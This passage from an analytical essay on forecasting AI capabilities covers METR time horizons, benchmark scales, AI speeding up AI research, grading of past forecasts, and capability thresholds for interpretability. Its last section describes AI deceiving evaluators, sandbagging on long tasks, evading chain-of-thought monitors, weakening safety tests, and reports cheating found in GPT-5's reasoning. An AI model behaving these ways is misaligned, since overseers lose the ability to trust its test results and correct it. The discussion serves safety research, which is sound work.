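The starting point of 27 hours is the highest value that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for public models in METR's November 2026 update. The paper also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These two figures seem to conflict. Growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months is one doubling every 4.2 months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have produced 47 hours.

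The figures need not match, because METR measured the one-hour horizon on the original task set and the 27-hour horizon on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model could easily have a different horizon on each set. A doubling time also comes from the slope of a line fitted to several models, and that line doesn't have to pass exactly through the points for March 2025 and November 2026.

The forecast also depends on the period used to fit the trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days (seven months) over the whole historical record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the part of 2025 then available. A long period gives more data but includes older, slower progress, while a short one follows recent changes but depends on a handful of models. Here the long period would have misled a forecaster badly, since extrapolating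 at the seven-month rate gives barely a quarter of the horizon that METR found.

Small differences in the rate have large effects on distant dates. A forecaster starting from November 2026 would expect AI to handle tasks that take a working year around mid-2030 if the task horizon doubles every seven months, but in autumn 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The 21-month gap is about as long as the whole time to the threshold in Amodei's argument. The working year is only an example, since the ability that makes interpretability necessary may have little to do with task length.

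### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI's scale uses scores that already exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model *m* an ability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b. They predict the score with the equation

score = *σ*(*α*_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b)),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve and *α*_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by human time, whereas Ho and colleagues infer it from which models do well.

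They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one may share no benchmarks, but each shares some with the models in between, and these overlaps put both on the same scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The equation predicts that they will score 83 and 93 percent on WinoGrande, so the newer model looks only slightly better. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it would predict 23 and 88 percent. A forecaster who tracked only WinoGrande, the easier test, would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

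The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To express the rise in more familiar terms, Ho and colleagues related ability to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The match was good, with an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect.

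According to that line, a yearly rise of 0.55 units of ability multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives four. The confidence interval for the yearly rise corresponds to doubling times between 3.4 and 5 months. This is close to METR's result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the conversion uses METR's data. The steady rise in ability across dozens of other tests is more independent evidence.

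Ho and colleagues extended the trend three years, to October 2028, and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even assuming the trend continues, the upper end of that interval is more than eleven times the lower end.

A single ability number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change the apparent rate of progress. Anthropic maintains its own version of Epoch AI's index, and the two can give different results. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, and that mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's.

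Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A forecast for an ability that is harder to check, such as sustained deception, shouldn't simply use the rate for programming.

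### How measurement errors move the date

The time a task takes humans is a less regular measure of its difficulty than METR's smooth horizon trend suggests. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty rose with human time for tasks under 2 minutes and over 30 minutes, but hardly at all in between. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

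The flexible curve predicted success better on tasks left out of the fit. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave nearly the same estimates, so the problem affects the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with task length beyond the current tasks, which take up to 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off there, time horizons could rise sharply after a modest gain in ability, while a steep rise in difficulty would make them stall. They also found that their estimates of ability, rescaled but not converted into human time, matched METR's trend almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of improving ability even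 where its hours and minutes are less meaningful than they appear.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from very few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included this uncertainty, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 27-hour horizon into one of about 12 or 62 hours.

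Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, which shifts the line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would change the slope. If it did, long tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and METR would have underestimated recent growth.

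Horizons also get harder to measure when models fail few of the test tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had few very long tasks, and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on earlier ones. The new, harder tasks in the November update should help, because even the best models still fail some of them.

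If a horizon is wrong by a factor of *c*, the date on which the trend reaches a given target moves by *d* × log₂ *c*. The table applies this to the errors above, with a doubling time *d* of 3.6 months.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling mistake METR corrected | up to 20 percent lower | about 1 month later |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28 to 47 percent higher | 1 to 2 months earlier |
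| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4 months earlier or later |
| Interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 months from end to end |

Even the largest of these is small compared with the shortfall of three to nine years in Amodei's figures. Because growth is rapid, a large error in the level moves the date by only a few months. An error in the doubling time matters more as the forecast gets longer. A 10 percent error changes the 22-month wait for year-long tasks by about two months, but a return to the old seven-month doubling time would nearly double the wait.

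METR's data can't rule out such a change. Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the same results in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Measuring existing models more precisely would do little to show which curve is right, because that depends partly on whether AI is beginning to speed up the research that produces better AI.

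### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The formula for *H*(*t*) assumes a constant doubling time. If better AI helps researchers build the next model faster, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Going from 27 hours to a working year would then take 17 months, compared with 22 at a constant rate. If improvements instead became harder to find, and each doubling took 10 percent longer than the one before, the same increase would take 29 months.

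Researchers' impressions of their own speed are poor evidence of such a feedback loop. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey that the report drew on. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

A large gain in one part of the work may also add little to the whole. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled projects in which the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, though colleagues disagree with some of the assumptions. If coding takes half of a project's time, for example, even instant coding can only double the project's speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds it very unlikely that AI has quadrupled the productivity of Anthropic's staff in the fullest sense, which would mean that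 AI helps the company as much as if every employee did all kinds of work four times as fast.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark results, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

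The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's capability index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

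METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of the evidence for the 80 percent figure.

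METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" before publication. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The report is still more useful than a company's unsupported statement, because METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of data that METR says had several plausible readings.

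Anthropic's statements show how much can depend on private details. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic's public August report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator, and Anthropic conceded in that version that the overall effect might exceed 2.

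The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation for the change at Anthropic, which is that the company may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so a doubling at one company doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research.

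This explanation fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but much of the support for that estimate is redacted. If progress on all tasks had doubled in speed, a four-month doubling time should have fallen to about two months, but METR's November update reported 3.6 months. That figure covers public models from several companies and may include the period before Anthropic's acceleration, so it doesn't contradict METR's estimate for one company.

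METR studied only Anthropic, so its assessment is reasonable evidence that one leading developer has sped up, but not that the whole field has doubled its pace. Forecasts also depend on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, Cotra warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. As Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

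AI has progressed fastest on well-specified tasks, but research involves more than those. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that it improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose what to study, that could limit the feedback loop even as AI takes over the coding.

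Later data could help distinguish these possibilities. After OpenAI's jump in 2024, its progress continued at a faster but roughly constant rate. If Anthropic's progress does the same, forecasters can put a shorter doubling time into the old formula. If it keeps getting faster, any date based on a constant doubling time will be too late, and safety researchers will have less time than forecast.

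## How past capability forecasts turned out

Many predictions about 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, though it is too early to check forecasts for 2027. The results show how far off careful forecasters can be when predicting about a year ahead. Forecasts of when AI will match the best human experts can't be checked yet, so the main evidence about their reliability is how much forecasters have revised them.

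### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution rule, set in advance, that specifies what will count as the answer, on what date and according to which source. "The best published score on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, will exceed 62 percent by 31 December 2025" comes close to having such a rule, while "AI will get much better at hacking" has none. The forecaster then gives a probability or, if the question asks for a number, a median and an interval.

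For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 60 percent to an event scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the average score. When the true chance is 60 percent, stating 60 percent gives an average of 0.24, and stating 90 percent gives 0.33.

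Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance will happen. Checking this takes many questions, because a forecaster whose "80 percent" events happen only 60 percent of the time in the long run still has about a one in six chance of seeing at least eight out of ten happen.

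The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This 48 percent hit rate isn't enough to judge the forecasts, because it would be excellent for predictions made with 50 percent confidence and poor for predictions made with 90 percent confidence.

Several forecasts about a single trend provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. If *n* forecast errors all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent errors. Forecasts for five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. A forecaster can do well on all five by correctly guessing only that AI will progress quickly that year.

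Even a tournament on varied subjects can fail to distinguish good forecasters from slightly better ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much between questions that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

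### What 421 people expected of 2025

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The publication AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, though usually for five years or less. The group was inclined to expect fast progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

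The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which came out after some people had answered.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
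| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two of the medians were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The Cybench forecasts missed by the most, and Epoch AI looked at the reasons people gave for them. Some had argued that the tasks were hard but had not extended the trend in earlier scores. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

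People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead therefore doesn't help much in choosing between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2045.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. These levels are closer to capability thresholds than benchmark scores are. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to prove a lack of skill, but the one bad miss was on weapons, where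 forecasters had doubted that a model could give beginners meaningful help. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects were too low for revenue and too high for growth in public concern. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from Epoch AI's corrected figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters expected would have given only about $19 billion. The forecast for public concern was that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

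### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a detailed story in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. It includes many dated figures so that readers can check them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. For example, they predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but scores reached only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

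Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's predicted pace, but the figure depends on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, which they trusted less because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A year of the scenario takes over 18 months at 65 percent of the predicted pace and about 14 months at 84 percent.

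The time horizon result depended even more on method. METR's 80 percent horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

The worst result was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research. The blog Second Thoughts noted that uplift had reached only 17 percent of the prediction, and that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. This is a serious objection because uplift is what turns gradual progress into an explosion in the scenario. In reply to a reader's comment on its grading, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario, wrote that the uplift grade was arguably too harsh. The group had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before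 a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Uplift did grow during the year, but from a lower base than the group had assumed.

In August 2026 the group estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Newer data explains some of the rise, but the group had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that the scenario had predicted poorly.

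### Forecasts of the 2026 time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Superforecasters have outstanding forecasting records, mainly on geopolitical questions. The survey gave the best 80 percent horizon as 1.5 hours and asked participants how long it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 hours among AI experts and 3 hours among the public.

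On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nearly all the progress that superforecasters had expected to take more than eight months had already happened.

The superforecasters' median forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as the long-run trend. The forecast failed partly because recent growth had been faster and partly because the starting figure was out of date. Anthropic had been using the Mythos preview internally since 24 February, eight weeks before the survey opened. Published measurements are always some months behind, and this lag matters more as the doubling time gets shorter.

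The survey's longer-range forecasts also look too slow. The median superforecaster expected the 80 percent horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so it would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the old rate of doubling every seven months.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. Cotra's predictions were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too low for revenue. In January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest 50 percent time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. If the horizon doubled twice in 2026, which is about the long-run rate, it would reach 19 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth might have been faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile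 of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the figure literally, but noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With ten more months of progress to come, it seemed implausible to Cotra that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

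The January forecast has held up better than the March one. METR's November update estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, close to the original median and well inside the original range. The comparison is imperfect because the November figure comes from new and harder tasks, and the year isn't over. But Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks and made the forecast anyway. The measurement that prompted the revision had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range of the January forecast, so it was weak evidence for abandoning that forecast. At the start of February, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 34 percent chance to a horizon above 24 hours, so their forecast was also slightly low.

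Cotra also predicted whether ten particular tasks would be possible by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80 percent chance and five harder ones about 20 percent. In August, Cotra assessed these predictions with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Area | Easier task (80 percent) | Harder task (20 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
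| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent text or story game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done in spirit |

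The paper was a borderline case. AI had proved new theorems, but when Cotra posted about this on X, several people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted.

The probabilities look reasonable. If they were well calibrated, AI would be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it could do about three easier tasks and one harder one, and was close on a fourth easier task. This count depends heavily on judgement. The two AI models disagreed about the birthday party task, and nobody had formally tested most of the tasks.

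The most important forecasts in the set are the hardest to score. Cotra gave a 10 percent chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. If it doesn't happen, Cotra's Brier score on that question will be 0.01, and someone who said 1 percent will score 0.0001. That difference is too small to show who had the better estimate, even though a safety team would plan very differently for a 10 percent chance than for a 1 percent chance.

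### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The project defines this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows the median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027.

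| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers made the last of these changes look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. But 2027 had been the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were already later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and gives later years 70 percent in total has a mode of 2027 but a later median. Anyone using such a forecast to set a deadline needs to know whether the year given is the mode or the median.

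By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and added two new methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on extrapolating revenue. For the first, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Both new methods agreed closely with the older method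 based on time horizons, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident.

Three months later the group revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

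The biggest influence on the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The group calculated that the estimate implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In the February grading, the closely related measure of uplift had been the one furthest behind the scenario.

The group's model had given this result less than a 4 percent chance, even with its most aggressive settings. METR's estimate was also very uncertain. If METR's findings were five times as likely with a real 1.7-fold speed-up as without one, a 4 percent starting probability would rise only to 17 percent. To treat the speed-up as likely to be real, the group had to conclude that its model was wrong, but it could not establish why. However, several simpler methods that don't rely on the model supported the revision, giving dates between July 2027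 and mid-2028.

Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a forecaster who fully uses each piece of evidence should be as likely to move the date later as earlier. Kokotajlo's dates moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row. A forecaster who reacts too slowly to evidence would produce runs like these, though seven revisions are too few to prove much.

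A research leader who adopted Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 would have expected almost five years before AI matched top experts. By November the group's members gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of that happening before 2028, less than 14 months away. Part of the change is definitional, because since August the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Even so, a five-year interpretability project begun in January would have lost most of its expected time before the end of its first year.

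### The errors in months

Scheduling research requires forecast errors measured in time rather than percentage points. If Cybench scores rose steadily through 2025, they passed the forecast of 62 percent after about seven months, so the forecast was about five months too late. The table applies similar reasoning to the other results, using a doubling time of 3.6 months for Cotra's horizons and four months for the superforecasters'. The figures are rough because scores don't rise steadily.

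| Forecast | When progress reached the forecast level |
|---|---|
| Survey: RE-Bench and FrontierMath | within a month of the forecast date |
| Survey: OSWorld | 3 months early |
| Survey: Cybench | 5 months early |
| Survey: AI company revenue | 5 months early |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified | about 9 months late, at the 2025 rate |
| *AI 2027*, at 65 to 75 percent of the predicted pace | 4 to 6 months late for each year forecast |
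| Superforecasters: 80 percent horizon for the end of 2026 | about 7 months early |
| Cotra: 24-hour horizon, January 2026 | within a month |
| Cotra: 100-hour horizon, March 2026 | at least 7 months late |
| Cotra: ten tasks, at 1.3 to 1.5 times the expected speed | 3 to 4 months early |

Forecasts made about a year ahead were typically off by three to seven months. Forecasters erred in both directions on benchmarks but clearly underestimated revenue and AI's help with weapons. The scenario, which expected the fastest progress, was the main forecast to overestimate AI progress as a whole. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found a similar pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within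 six months generally took six to 18.

If errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, a threshold expected in two years could come six to 14 months early or late. An error that large is enough to ruin a tightly planned project, but it would not close the gap of at least three years between Amodei's dates for powerful AI and for mature interpretability. Todd's rule for company leaders would stretch Amodei's one or two years to between one and six, and even the fastest interpretability research would finish in time only at the long end of that range. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so it may not apply to forecasts of this length.

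Amodei's forecast will soon be easier to judge, because its early 2027 date is only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated Anthropic's prediction more precisely and gave powerful AI by that date a probability of about 6 percent. If the forecast turned out wrong, that would not show whether powerful AI was one more year away or ten.

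## Which capability makes interpretability necessary

Even an exact capability forecast can't set a deadline for interpretability until developers know which capability makes it necessary. Premise 2 of the deadline argument is that they can name this capability threshold. Amodei chose "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields. But a safety team needs interpretability when its other checks stop working, which could happen well before or after that point. At least four abilities could defeat those checks.

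### Four candidate thresholds

Forecasters have paid the most attention to the automation of AI research. If AI agents design, train and test a company's next model, the company's human researchers see only a small part of the work and may not notice when something is wrong. An agent with aims of its own could weaken a safety test or pass those aims on to the next model. Interpretability would give the company a way to check the agents before trusting them with this work.

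Several forecasts cover this threshold but define it differently. The "superhuman AI researcher" that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would make a company's human researchers dispensable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes two milestones. The company says it had achieved the first, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, by September 2026. It plans to reach the second, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, explains that this second system could set its own research questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

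The ability to deceive evaluators has no such curve, and one would be hard to plot because a model that deceives well gets the same test score as an honest one. Interpretability would add the independent evidence that Amodei wanted to guard against models that behave well only when tested.

Deception could also distort the other curves. If a model deliberately does badly on long tasks, its measured time horizon will be too short, and the forecast date for any threshold based on time horizons will be too late. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of its written reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also found many cases of cheating.

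Chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning, would fail against a model that could plan something harmful without writing out the plan. Interpretability is the natural replacement because it examines the model's computation directly. A forecast of when models will gain the ability to plan this way would have to predict how well monitors will work on future models. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set the goal of establishing scaling laws for monitor performance.

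The remaining candidate is the ability to act alone for long periods, which produces more activity than people can read. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Its researchers could not have reviewed all of it even if they had done nothing else. An interpretability tool running alongside the agents could pick out the moments a person should review.

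METR's time horizon doesn't measure this ability. It is expressed in human working time, and METR reports that agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they can complete. At five times human speed, a 27-hour task would keep an agent busy for less than six hours. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a short time horizon could work unattended for weeks on a long list of easy jobs.

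### How far the choice moves the date

Time horizons still show how much the forecast date depends on the choice of threshold. A 27-hour horizon would have to double about 2.6 times to reach a working month (167 hours) and about 6.2 times to reach a working year (2,000 hours). Choosing the year instead of the month makes the forecast date 13 months later if horizons double every 3.6 months, and 25 months later if they double every seven months.

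The wait also depends on the required success rate. If the odds of success again halve each time the task length doubles, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds two doublings to the wait, and accepting 20 percent removes two.

| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long task, 20 percent success | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
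| Month-long task, 50 percent success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Month-long task, 80 percent success | 4.6 | 17 months | 32 months |
| Year-long task, 50 percent success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Year-long task, 80 percent success | 8.2 | 30 months | 57 months |

At the faster rate, the earliest and latest dates are more than two years apart, which is more than the likely error of six to 14 months in a two-year forecast. Even if interpretability researchers knew the doubling time exactly, they still might not know whether they had until early 2027 or the spring of 2029.

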